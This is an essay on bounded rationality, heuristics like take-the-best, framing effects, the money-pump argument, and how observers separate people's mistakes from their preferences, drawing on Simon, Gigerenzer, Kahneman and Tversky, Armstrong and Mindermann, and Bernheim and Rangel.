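In a 1956 paper, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, Simon asked how little an animal needs to know to stay alive. His animal moves along branching paths, and a few of the branch points have food. It wanders until it sees food, then takes the shortest route there and eats, without ever comparing one meal with another.

Let p be the share of points with food, d the number of paths leading on from each point, v the number of moves ahead the animal can see, and H the number of moves it can make between meals without starving. Each move brings dᵛ new points into view. The animal needs v moves to reach food once it has seen it, which leaves H − v moves for searching. It starves if none of the points that come into view has food, so

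chance of starving = (1 − p)^((H − v) · dᵛ).

Suppose an animal can make 103 moves between meals and see three moves ahead. Ten paths lead from each point, and one point in 10,000 has food. The animal has 100 moves for searching, and each brings 1,000 new points into view. The table shows how its chances of finding food in time change with its abilities and its surroundings.

| | Chance of starving before the next meal |
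|---|---|
| Animal as described | 1 in 22,000 |
| Can go 33 moves longer without food | 1 in 600,000 |
| Sees four moves ahead | 1 in 10⁴³ |
| Sees only two moves ahead | 36% |
| Food is ten times rarer | 37% |

The animal's simple rule works very well in the first row and fails badly in the last, though the animal is the same in both. If it also needed water, it would not have to weigh food against drink, because it could look for whichever was running low. In his autobiography, *Models of My Life*, Simon called the model a practicable design for a creature of bounded rationality.

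He also turned it into a short story, which Club Troppo's *A short story by Herbert Simon* (2020) reprints. Hugo lives alone in a castle where each room takes ten minutes to cross and has four or five exits. A few rooms contain a meal, and the doors are glass, so he can see five or six rooms ahead. Suppose each room has four exits, he can see five rooms ahead, and one room in 10,000 has food. Each room he enters brings 1,024 new rooms into view, so he should spot a meal after about ten rooms, or 100 minutes. In the story, finding a meal usually takes him an hour or two.

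Then Hugo starts to care what kind of bread is on the table. If he accepts only one meal in five, he must search for about eight hours, by the same calculation. In the story he keeps records, awards points to his meals and walks 20 or 30 miles a day, and his scores go down. The castle and his eyesight have not changed, but his aspiration level no longer suits them.

Simon later compared the mind and the environment to the two blades of scissors, because you can't explain how scissors cut by studying one blade. His chapter *The Psychology of Thinking*, on the same theme, begins with an ant crossing a beach. The ant's path is so irregular that a drawing of it could pass for the track of a skier or a sailing boat. The path is irregular mostly because the ant walks around pebbles and dunes, so someone who saw only the drawing might think the ant's mind is much more complicated than it is.

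### Deciding for one good reason

Gigerenzer and his colleagues built a research programme on Simon's scissors analogy. They call a strategy ecologically rational if it suits the environment in which a person uses it. To test this, a researcher identifies the person's goal and available strategies, then works out which environments each strategy does best in.

Their best-known strategy is take-the-best, which chooses between two options by looking for a single good reason. Suppose someone has to say which of two towns has more people. The person knows some facts about each, called cues, and ranks them by validity, which is how often a cue points to the larger town when it distinguishes between two towns. The figures in this example are invented.

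| Cue | Validity | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts large trade fairs | 90% | No | No |
| Has a top-division football team | 85% | Yes | No |
| Is on an intercity railway | 78% | No | Yes |
| Is a state capital | 75% | No | Yes |
| Has a university | 70% | No | Yes |

The person starts with trade fairs. Neither town has them, so the person moves on to football. Town A has a team and Town B doesn't, so the person stops and picks Town A. The last three cues all favour Town B, but the person never looks at them. Tallying, another simple rule, means counting the cues that favour each town, which would put Town B ahead by three to one.

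Ignoring the later cues makes no difference to the choice if the early cues matter enough. Suppose the correct weights for the five cues are 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each weight is larger than all the later ones combined, so later cues can't overturn the first difference between two towns, and take-the-best always agrees with the full sum. If Town A has only the second cue and Town B has only the last three, Town A wins by 8 to 7. With weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, Town B wins by 6 to 4, and take-the-best wrongly picks Town A.

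The two methods also agree when one option is at least as good as the other on every cue, or never falls behind in a running count down the list of cues. Arkes and colleagues cite Özgür Şimşek's 2013 study of 51 environments, in which at least one of these three conditions held in 90 to 97 per cent of comparisons.

### Why less information can predict better

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested simple rules against multiple regression, the standard statistical method for finding the weights that best fit a set of data. They used 20 environments, which included school dropout rates and the fertility of fish, according to Collins in *Model complexity*. Each method learned from half of the cases in an environment and then predicted the other half.

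| Method | Cues examined, on average | Right on the cases it learned from | Right on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression did best on the cases it had already seen and worst on new ones. Some of the patterns it fitted were accidental, such as a cue that went with large towns in only one half of the data.

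Statisticians explain this by dividing the average squared error of a prediction into parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is how far a method's predictions are off on average, variance is how much they change from one sample to another, and noise is what no method could predict. Suppose a cue adds 1 point to the right answer, but each observation of its effect includes random error with a variance of 16. Estimating the effect from n observations gives no bias and a variance of 16/n, while ignoring the cue gives a squared bias of 1 and no variance.

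| Observations | Error from estimating the cue's effect | Error from ignoring the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 1 |

When data are scarce, a simple rule can beat a complicated one, even if the complicated one takes no effort to use. In one case, it is better to ignore a relevant cue when there are fewer than 16 observations. Defending shortcuts as a way to save effort assumes that they give up some accuracy. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, reject the idea that this is always so.

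The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several reasons for caution. A person has to rank the cues before using take-the-best, and the count of 2.4 cues leaves out that work. The 1999 contest also omitted the standard methods of machine learning, and Nick Chater, Mike Oaksford and colleagues found in 2003 that some of them did as well as take-the-best. Nearly all of this evidence comes from computer simulations, which show how well the rule would work if people used it, but not whether they do. Even its defenders have to require some consistency, because nobody can follow a circular ranking of cues.

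Defending framing effects in the same way would require a similar contest. Someone would have to collect descriptions that people meet in ordinary life and test whether people who accept the wording choose better than people who reword every problem. Accepting the wording might work well when an honest doctor describes the options and badly when an insurance salesman does.

### The 1996 exchange

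In 1996 Kahneman and Tversky answered Gigerenzer's criticisms in *Psychological Review*, and Gigerenzer replied in the same issue. They were arguing about which rule an observer can hold a person to when judging probabilities, and the same question applies to framing.

One of Tversky and Kahneman's main cases was Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared about discrimination as a student. Most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That can't be right if "likely" means mathematical probability, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

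Gigerenzer's best argument was that statisticians disagree about whether probability applies to a single person. On one respectable view, probabilities describe how often something happens in a long series. No rule of probability then covers Linda alone, and a psychologist who marks the answer wrong is applying one school's rule as if everyone accepted it. When researchers ask about frequencies, such as how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, the rule clearly applies and people do much better. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a 1988 study by Klaus Fiedler in which the error rate fell from 77 to 27 per cent.

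Kahneman and Tversky's best reply was an example that needs no theory of probability: a particular patient is less likely to die within a week than within a year. Most people think that statement is true, not meaningless, and would call denying it a mistake. If no rule applied to single cases, nobody could criticise someone who denied it. Kahneman and Tversky also reported that the error returned in questions about frequencies when each person judged only one of the two descriptions and so couldn't compare them.

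The reply refutes the claim that single cases have no rules, but it doesn't show that the people who answered the Linda problem were using "likely" in the mathematical sense. Researchers have to check that. A bet settles the meaning, because a ticket that pays if Linda is a bank teller pays whenever a ticket on her being a feminist bank teller does. On the larger issue, Gigerenzer still objects in *The rationality wars* (2024) to psychologists who took a theory of logical consistency as a universal norm for how individuals should decide.

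### The money pump

The money pump is the usual argument that inconsistency is costly. Suppose Ann prefers a concert ticket to a theatre ticket, a theatre ticket to a film ticket, and a film ticket to a concert ticket. Suppose also that she will pay $1 to swap any ticket for one she prefers. She starts with a film ticket and $30.

1. She pays $1 to swap the film ticket for a theatre ticket, and has $29.
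2. She pays $1 to swap the theatre ticket for a concert ticket, and has $28.
3. She pays $1 to swap the concert ticket for a film ticket, and has $27.

She now has the ticket she started with and $3 less. After ten rounds she has no money. But this happens only if somebody offers her the trades, her preferences stay the same throughout, and she doesn't notice what is going on. If she sees all three trades coming, she can refuse the first.

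In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two gambles. One gave a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1. The other gave an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. The average payoffs are almost equal, at $3.86 and $3.85. Many people chose to play the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. Psychologists have often found this pattern, which they call a preference reversal.

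Arkes and colleagues show how a trader could exploit this. Suppose Bob has $2. He prefers the safer ticket but prices it at $3 and the riskier one at $5. He buys the riskier ticket for $5, which leaves him $3 in debt, and gladly swaps it for the safer one. The trader then buys the safer ticket for $3. Bob now has no ticket and no money, so he has lost $2 through three trades he wanted to make.

### Looking for people who lose

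Arkes and colleagues searched the research literature for evidence that real people lose like this.

| Rule of consistency | Publications their searches found | Evidence of a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 107 | Nobody became a money pump |
| The same preference whether people choose or name a price | 1,036 | Four studies tested for a cost |
| The same preference under equivalent descriptions | 11, plus the framing studies listed in or citing Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis | Indirect signs in a few studies of negotiation |
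| No reversal between two options when a third becomes available | 200 | None |

They also asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples. Respondents named ten studies, and only one deserved a closer look. In it, people placed imaginary bets that broke the conjunction rule, as in the Linda problem. Tversky and Kahneman had found something similar in 1983 with real payoffs.

In the four studies that exploited preference reversals, people lost money, but most soon learned. Todd Cherry and colleagues reported in 2003 that 33 per cent of choices were reversals at first, about half as many after three rounds, and fewer than 5 per cent after nine. In one of the groups that Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu studied in 1990, reversals fell from 55 to 1 after three trades. The exception is a 1985 study by Joyce Berg and colleagues, in which reversals stayed as common as before, although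 their average cost fell by 39 per cent.

The survey suggests that the money pump poorly describes ordinary life. It is weaker evidence that inconsistency is harmless, as Arkes and colleagues accept. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to measure, or they may have looked for it, found none and not published. The people who learned also had a trader taking their money every few minutes, while someone choosing a pension may never find out how the alternative would have turned out.

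The list of searches also omits dominance. A person who chooses a dominated option loses by definition, as with the dominated pairs of gambles, so an observer needs to find out only how often people do this and how much they lose.

A few studies have compared consistent people with inconsistent ones. Arkes and colleagues cite an experiment on more than 800 people by Nathan Berg, Catherine Eckel and Cathleen Johnson (2011), in which those who violated expected utility theory and were inconsistent over time earned more on average. In another study, Berg and colleagues asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, about PSA testing, a blood test for prostate cancer. The consistency of their beliefs did not correlate with accuracy, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. But the men's beliefs did not explain which of them had taken the test, so the study could hardly have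 shown that inconsistent beliefs led to worse decisions.

### Losses outside the laboratory

One of the better examples of harm from framing comes from two of the survey's own authors, Hertwig and Gigerenzer. In 2003 they and Samuel Lindsey gave legal professionals and law students realistic files on rape cases in which the only evidence was a DNA match. Some versions gave the test's accuracy as conditional probabilities, such as the chance of a match if the defendant was not the source. Others gave the same information as counts, such as how many people in every 100,000 would match without being the source.

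| | Probabilities | Counts |
|---|---|---|
| 27 professionals: worked out the right chance that he was the source | 13% | 68% |
| 27 professionals: voted guilty | 45% | 32% |
| 127 students: worked out the right chance | 1% | 44% |
| 127 students: voted guilty | 55% | 33% |

With so few professionals, their gap of 13 points could be chance, but the students' gap is less likely to be. These were not real trials. If the effect carried over to real ones, a defendant whose expert witness happened to use probabilities would face a higher risk of prison on the same evidence.

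In October 1995, British regulators warned that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of a dangerous blood clot. The risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and researchers estimate that England and Wales had about 13,000 additional abortions the following year. Gigerenzer often tells this story to show the damage that bad descriptions do. But women who read only the word "doubled" didn't learn how small the risk was, so they had less information than the full figures would have given them, and the case is not a clean example of broken invariance.

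In a 1998 study of 10,000 accounts at an American broker, the economist Terrance Odean found that people were about one and a half times as likely to sell a share that had risen since they bought it as one that had fallen. Over the next year, the winners they sold did better than the losers they kept by an average of 3.4 percentage points. In 2015 Justin Birru found that this tendency to sell winners disappeared after companies split their shares. Someone who bought a share at $80 and saw it rise to $100 has two shares at $50 after a two-for-one split, and may take the gain for a loss. Describing the same wealth differently seems to have changed what people sold. But investors can also learn something about a company's prospects from a split, so the two descriptions may not give them exactly the same information.

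The clearest losses come from choosing a dominated option, which is one that is worse than another whatever happens. Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor (2017) examined the health insurance choices of 23,894 employees at an American firm where many of the plans were dominated. For instance, an employee might pay $600 more in premiums to avoid at most $500 of medical bills. Most employees chose a dominated plan, and they overspent by an amount equal to 24 per cent of their premiums. Most did not switch to a better plan the next year, which is evidence against the idea that people learn to avoid costly mistakes. Poorer employees were more likely to choose a dominated plan. Follow-up experiments suggested that the main cause was a poor understanding of insurance. The study doesn't show how much of the loss came from the way the plans were worded.

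An observer can rarely tell how much a choice costs from the rule it breaks. A preference reversal in a laboratory may cost someone nothing, or $2 before they notice, while an employee who picks a dominated health plan pays for it every month.

### What markets can and cannot show

Many economists have thought they could avoid these questions by studying markets instead of people. In his Nobel lecture, Simon complained that Fritz Machlup, Milton Friedman and other economists had placed the study of how people decide outside economics. Friedman's method allowed economists to treat people as if they maximised, however they actually decided, as long as the predictions were right.

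In 1962 Gary Becker showed how little we can infer about people from a correct prediction of their behavior. A demand curve slopes down if people buy less of something when its price rises, and textbooks derive this from rational choice. Becker imagined shoppers who choose at random among the combinations of goods that use up their whole budget. Suppose each has $60 to spend on apples and oranges, and oranges always cost $1.

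| | Average apples bought | Average oranges bought |
|---|---|---|
| Apples cost $1, budget $60 | 30 | 30 |
| Apples cost $2, budget $60 | 15 | 30 |
| Apples cost $2, budget $90 | 22.5 | 45 |

When apples double in price, the average shopper buys half as many, because shoppers can no longer afford the larger amounts. In the bottom row, shoppers get enough extra money to keep buying 30 of each, and they still switch towards oranges. With thousands of shoppers, the total would be as smooth as if everyone had calculated, though any one of them might buy 5 apples this week and 50 the next at the same prices.

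The totals also don't show how much the shoppers lose. Suppose both fruits cost $1 and an experimenter pays each shopper, in cents, the number of apples times the number of oranges in their basket. The best basket has 30 of each and earns $9. Shoppers who choose at random earn $6 on average, so they lose a third of the money they could have earned, even though the demand curve looks exactly as it should.

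Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder did something similar with a whole market in 1993. Their computer traders named random prices in an auction where buyers and sellers could accept each other's offers at any time. They measured efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the market achieved. Suppose two buyers value an item at $100 and $60, and two sellers can supply it at a cost of $40 and $80. The largest possible gain is $60, when the $100 buyer trades with the $40 seller. If the $100 buyer trades with the $80 seller and the $60 buyer with the $40 seller, each trade gains $20. The total is then $40, and efficiency is 67 per cent.

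| Traders | Average efficiency across five markets |
|---|---|
| Random offers with no limit | 78% |
| Random offers, but never at a loss | 98.7% |
| People | 97.6% |

One rule, that nobody may trade at a loss, was enough to make random traders do as well as people. Their prices jumped around more than people's did, but tended to approach the textbook price during each trading period. Buyers who valued the item most could make the highest offers, so they usually traded early and left the less valuable trades until last. But in 1997 Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed that in markets with other patterns of supply and demand, the random traders' average price can stay far from the textbook price.

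Budgets and trading rules can therefore make a total look rational even when the individuals aren't, and rational individuals can also produce a total that looks irrational. Suppose three housemates vote on a shared holiday. From best to worst, the first ranks the options beach, city, mountains, the second city, mountains, beach, and the third mountains, beach, city. By two votes to one, the household prefers the beach to the city, the city to the mountains, and the mountains to the beach. A travel agent could keep charging the household to change its booking, although each housemate's ranking is consistent.

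## Separating mistakes from preferences

Suppose Nora answers both versions of the disease problem, a week apart. She takes the sure programme when she reads that it will save 200 of the 600 people, and the gamble when she reads that 400 people will die under the sure programme. An observer can see these choices, but not what Nora wants or how she gets from what she wants to a decision. Many combinations of the two would produce the same choices. Economists call this an identification problem. At least five accounts fit Nora:

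| What Nora wants | How she decides | Which choice was a mistake | Evidence that would support this |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most survivors on average | She reads "200" and "400" as "at least" | Neither, given what she believed | She stops switching when the numbers say "exactly" |
| Certainty | The word "die" pushes her into gambling | The gamble | She takes the sure programme when she reads complete descriptions, and disowns the gamble |
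| A chance to save everyone | The word "saved" makes her too cautious | The sure programme | She gambles when she reads complete descriptions, and disowns the sure programme |
| She has no settled ranking | She follows the wording | Neither | She can't rank the programmes on reflection, and still switches if the sure one saves a few more people |
| To secure gains and avoid losses, as the wording presents them | She takes what she values most each time | Neither by her own values, though the pair breaks invariance | She keeps both answers after agreeing that the programmes are the same |

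Two observers can agree about everything Nora did and still disagree about which choice was her mistake. One who thinks she wants certainty will say it was the gamble, while one who thinks she wants a chance to save everyone will say it was the sure programme.

The evidence in the last column can rule out some accounts, but using it requires assumptions. If Nora takes the sure programme after reading complete descriptions, the observer has to assume that complete descriptions reveal what she wants. If she later rejects the gamble she chose, the observer has to assume that her later judgement is better than her original one.

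### Why watching people isn't enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied whether a machine could learn what people want by observing them. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. The planner p is the rule that turns those wants into behaviour, and it includes all the person's biases and shortcuts. If π stands for what the person does in every situation, a pair fits the person when

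p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that any R fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line: let p be the planner that produces π from every R. Three of the pairs that always fit are especially odd. This is how they apply to Nora:

| Account | Value of the programme she takes | Value of the other programme | Her rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 | 0 | Take whichever is worth more |
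| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Take whichever is worth less |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Take the sure programme after "saved" and the gamble after "die", whatever they are worth |

If Nora is fully rational, she wants exactly what she chooses, even when she chooses different programmes under different wordings. If she is anti-rational, everything she does is a mistake. If she is indifferent, she wants nothing and can't make a mistake. Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

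When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Some invented figures show why choosing the simplest account doesn't help. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of Nora's behaviour has a million characters. Every account that fits has to reproduce that behaviour, so none can be much shorter. The three odd accounts add only a short rule, perhaps 100 characters. A sensible account, in which Nora wants certainty and certain wordings mislead her, might need another 50,000 characters to record which of her choices were mistakes and how bad they were.

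The sensible account also has a mirror image, in which all of Nora's wants are reversed and her planner reverses them again before she acts. The mirror image is barely more complex, because it adds little more than two minus signs. If we prefer simpler accounts, we will therefore choose the odd ones over the sensible one, and we won't be able to tell the sensible one from its mirror image.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the odd accounts are among the simplest, and that the mirror image is about as simple as the original, for any programming language that can express a few basic steps briefly. Their claim that sensible accounts are longer is weaker. It is a conjecture, based mainly on how much detail an account of someone's biases needs. For example, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

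Nobody seriously believes that Nora is anti-rational, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that her behaviour alone can't rule it out. People often agree about what others want and where they have gone wrong, so they must share some assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and they compare their result to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. A machine that acted for people without such assumptions could do great harm, because whatever it did, some set of wants that fits their behaviour would make the loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

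### Assumptions that break the tie

The strongest assumption is that people always choose what they want. It settles what Nora wants, but only by ruling out mistakes in advance.

A weaker assumption is noisy rationality, which means that people usually choose what they want and that their slips are random. A common version gives the chance of choosing option i as

P(i) = e^(Rᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(Rⱼ).

If someone takes fruit instead of cake 73 per cent of the time, the fruit is worth about ln(73/27) ≈ 1 unit more to them. This works if their mistakes are random. But if they tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter, and the fruit is always there, this estimate of how much they prefer fruit wrongly includes the effect of its position.

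Other researchers assume that people have particular biases. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Owain Evans and colleagues (2015) allowed for short-sighted planning and steep discounting of delayed rewards, and inferred people's biases and preferences together. Armstrong and Mindermann also call a 2019 method promising. It starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to fit the behaviour of someone who makes systematic mistakes. That starting point is a normative assumption, because it makes a nearly rational account more likely than an anti-rational one.

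Recent experiments in economics assume that everyone prefers more money to less, which few people would dispute. This assumption let Oprea count wrong valuations of riskless "mirrors" as mistakes. But to draw conclusions about real lotteries, a researcher must also assume that people misvalue lotteries for the same reason they misvalue mirrors, which Oprea's critics deny.

Evidence about how a person reached a decision can also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that he can beat only with two particular cards. He is unlikely to have them, but he has been betting confidently. Alice stays in the game, and she could have either of two opposite goals. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded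 from his confidence that he will.

If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code. In one version, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if the chance is above one half. In the other, it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and stays in if the chance is below one half. But the observer has to know what each part of the program stands for, which is much harder to work out for a human brain. An observer could also wait for a hand in which Alice knows Bob's cards. If she folds a winning hand, she probably doesn't want the money, assuming she isn't anti-rational.

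### Recording the setting as well as the choice

Economists need a way to judge what is good for Nora without a complete theory of her mind. One approach is to record more about each choice. The standard model lists the options a person had, A, and the one they took. In *(A, f)*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008) add f, an observable feature of the situation that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options, such as the order of names on a ballot or the default on a website. They call f a frame, but "setting" is clearer because f is part of the situation, not of how the person sees it.

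Their simplest example is a person with one ranking and two moods. The person likes tea best, then coffee, then juice, and takes the best drink available in a good mood and the worst in a bad one. An observer who can't see the mood finds that when all three drinks are available, the person sometimes takes tea and sometimes juice, but never coffee. When only two are available, the person sometimes takes one and sometimes the other. No single ranking explains these choices, because never taking coffee from all three means that another drink ranks above it, but the person sometimes takes coffee over each of the others.

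Recording the mood makes the pattern clear, but the observer still has to decide which mood reveals the preference. If the bad mood does, the person likes juice best. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror image again, and a better record of the setting doesn't remove it.

Attention causes a similar problem. Suppose a shopper prefers plan B but notices plan A first. She takes A when she has time to look at only one plan, and B when she has time for both. A shopper who prefers A but notices B first does the reverse. An observer who doesn't record how much time each shopper had sees both of them sometimes take A and sometimes B. Salant and Rubinstein point out that a ranking built from such data gives the order in which a person notices things the same weight as what the person prefers. If the observer records how many plans a shopper could examine, the choices made in a hurry show what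 she notices first and the others show what she prefers. This assumes that she chooses the best of the plans she has looked at.

Satisficing can also mislead an observer about what someone prefers. Simon's house seller might accept either $16,000 or $25,000, depending on which offer came first, so a ranking based on those sales would treat the two as equal. Salant and Rubinstein warn against taking such a tie to mean that the seller is indifferent. Someone who could control the order would help the seller by putting the higher offers first.

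### A rule that never overrules the person

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, whose final version appeared in 2009, avoid hidden preferences altogether. Under their rule, x ranks above y if the person never chooses y when x is available, in any admissible setting. Suppose Nora can also have a programme that saves 250 people for certain, and she makes these choices:

| Programmes available | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording |
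|---|---|---|
| 200 for certain, 250 for certain | 250 | 250 |
| 200 for certain, gamble | 200 | Gamble |
| 250 for certain, gamble | 250 | Gamble |
| All three | 250 | Gamble |

She never chooses to save 200 people when she could save 250, so the rule ranks saving 250 above saving 200. She sometimes chooses the gamble over each sure programme and sometimes does the opposite, so the rule doesn't rank the gamble against either of them. The rule therefore counts saving 200 instead of 250 as a mistake, but it doesn't settle which option is better in the original problem.

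The rule can't produce a circular ranking, provided the person always chooses something. If tea ranked above coffee, coffee above juice and juice above tea, the person could never take any of the three when all were available. The rule also never overrules the person's choices. If Nora takes a programme in some admissible setting, no other programme available there can rank above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other rule that never overrules the person's choices leaves at least as many pairs unranked.

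However, the rule often can't rank two options. In Bernheim and Rangel's example, a shopper takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but buys nothing when there are thirty. Perhaps she doesn't want jam enough to search for it, or perhaps thirty jars overwhelm her. The rule doesn't rank the jam against buying nothing, and they accept that both judgements could be right.

The rule can rank more of the options if the observer counts fewer settings. If only the "saved" wording counts, the rule ranks 250 first, 200 second and the gamble last. If only the "die" wording counts, the gamble comes first and 200 last. The choice of which settings to count therefore decides where the gamble ranks, which the rule had left open. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) write in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that Bernheim and Rangel would exclude settings that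 impair a person's ability to take in, process or act on information.

Nora sees this as a reason to allow only complete descriptions and drop both standard wordings, since each leaves out half the result of the sure programme. The rule would then give a clear answer for more people, but not for everyone, because the framing effect was smaller but still present with complete descriptions in DeKay's 2026 experiment.

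The observer must also decide which features belong to the setting and which to the option, much as Broome had to decide when two outcomes count as different. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would stay the same if someone else chose for the person. A red car is still red when a friend picks it, so its colour belongs to the option. The time when the person chooses belongs to the setting. *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* objects to this approach and to Salant and Rubinstein's, arguing that settings can affect a person's welfare. For instance, a patient who reads only about deaths may choose the same operation as one who reads about survival, but be far more frightened the night before.

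### The rational agent inside

Many behavioural economists treat choices that change with the setting as errors and try to work out what the person would have chosen without those errors. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. They argue that this approach models a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, with preferences that an economist can recover by correcting the faults.

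In one experiment, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and asked what they would sell it for. The typical valuation was $3.12 in the first group and $7.12 in the second. It is hard to see why holding the mug should more than double its value, so something seems wrong. But the experiment gives no reason to call $7.12 too high rather than $3.12 too low, or to think there is a correct figure that both groups missed.

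Their main argument uses a cafeteria where Joe takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but that may still not settle which is better overall. If it doesn't, he can take whichever is at the front, as Joe does, without making a reasoning error. Removing Joe's limitations therefore need not uncover a hidden preference for either.

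Even if a perfectly rational person must rank every pair of options, as a defender could insist, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit. An arbitrary ranking invented by an imaginary person would hardly show what Joe wanted all along.

Infante and colleagues accept that people make a mistake when they buy identical electricity on a more expensive tariff, because everyone can agree on which tariff costs less. Their objection is strongest when a person's reasons don't determine which option to choose, and Nora may be in that position.

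Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker's 2001 proposal shows how purification works in practice. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers were inconsistent. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers, then replaces the decision weights with the true probabilities and removes loss aversion. Infante and colleagues object that replacing the weights treats them as false beliefs about the chances, although people in such surveys have just read the correct chances.

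In the disease problem, the correction wouldn't remove the inconsistency, because the curve of prospect theory's value function is enough on its own to reverse the choice. To remove it, the doctor would still have to answer the original question of whether to count survivors as gains or deaths as losses.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by separating rationality as coherence from rationality as a flawless process of reasoning hidden in the person. It argues that economists can define purified preferences by the first without assuming the second. This answers the objection that purification relies on bad psychology. But Nora's answers would be coherent if she always took the sure programme or if she always gambled, and coherence alone doesn't favour either.

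Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest aim, which they call regularisation. A doctor who must act for an unconscious patient can fit a consistent model to the patient's earlier answers because the decision requires one, without claiming to have found what the patient really wanted.

### How much rationality an interpreter must assume

The philosopher Donald Davidson faced an even harder identification problem, because he wanted to explain how anyone can understand another person's words as well as their choices. In *Problems of Rationality* (2004), he treats a choice as the result of belief and desire together, and agreement with a sentence as the result of belief and meaning together. An interpreter who starts out knowing none of these has to work out the person's beliefs, desires and meanings at the same time.

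The philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way to separate belief from desire. Suppose Nora doesn't care about the weather itself, and doesn't mind whether she gets $10 if it rains tomorrow or $10 if it stays dry. She must then think that rain has an even chance, however much she values $10. This works only if she wants the money and lets the chances guide her choice. Otherwise, we couldn't infer her beliefs from her indifference.

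Davidson concluded that all interpretation depends on an assumption like this. His principle of charity requires an interpreter to treat another person's beliefs and wants as largely coherent and, in essential respects, like the interpreter's own, because "great or obvious deviations from rationality" make it unclear what the person believes or wants. Suppose a woman carries an umbrella whenever it rains. Someone could claim that she longs to be soaked but always chooses the worst way to achieve it. By Davidson's principle, a longing that never leads her to seek what she longs for is hard to recognise as a desire. The principle therefore excludes this anti-rational account, but it is an assumption that interpreters bring to behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies it must be.

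Davidson still allows that particular acts can be irrational. Marcia Cavell explains in her introduction to the book that he thought a mental state could cause a belief or action without being a reason for it. Like David Lewis, he thought that a person can hold contradictory beliefs in separate parts of the mind. Someone who judges that it would be best to go to bed, but stays up to watch another episode, is irrational by her own standards. Her wish to watch is a reason to stay up, but it isn't a reason to ignore her own judgement. In the same way, the word "die" might cause Nora to gamble without giving her any reason to. Davidson's principle is consistent with both this account and the one in which "saved" misled her.

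Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, think Davidson asked for too much charity. They distinguish five strengths of the principle:

1. Do not assume in advance that people are irrational.
2. Do not give special favour to the view that they are.
3. Do not call people irrational without an account, supported by evidence, of what they are doing instead.
4. Call them irrational only on overwhelming evidence.
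5. Never call them irrational.

They defend the third version, arguing that the stricter ones would stop researchers from discovering real errors and teaching people to avoid them. One example compares a hospital with 15 births a day to another with 45. If boys and girls are equally likely, more than 60 per cent of the babies will be boys on about 15 per cent of days at the small hospital and about 7 per cent at the large one. People tend to think such unusual proportions are equally likely at both, which is wrong whatever hidden desires they may have.

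They admit that the case for charitable interpretation is stronger with choices, because some unknown belief or desire might justify almost any choice. But they want evidence of that belief or desire here too. Critics of betting experiments sometimes say that people who bet badly were maximising their amusement or self-esteem. That may be true, but a researcher doesn't have to accept it just because it would make the bets rational.

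Their rule requires an observer who calls Nora's gamble a mistake to explain how she made the mistake and support that explanation. She may have thought only about the deaths and forgotten that 200 people would live. If so, she should be unable to say how many would survive, and should choose differently once someone reminds her.

Too much charity about how people reason can also lead an investigator to judge their motives too harshly. Thagard and Nisbett take this point from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. If everyone reasons perfectly, people who harm others must be selfish or malicious. An investigator who insisted that the captain at Dryden had judged the ice on his wings perfectly would have to conclude that he didn't care whether his passengers lived.
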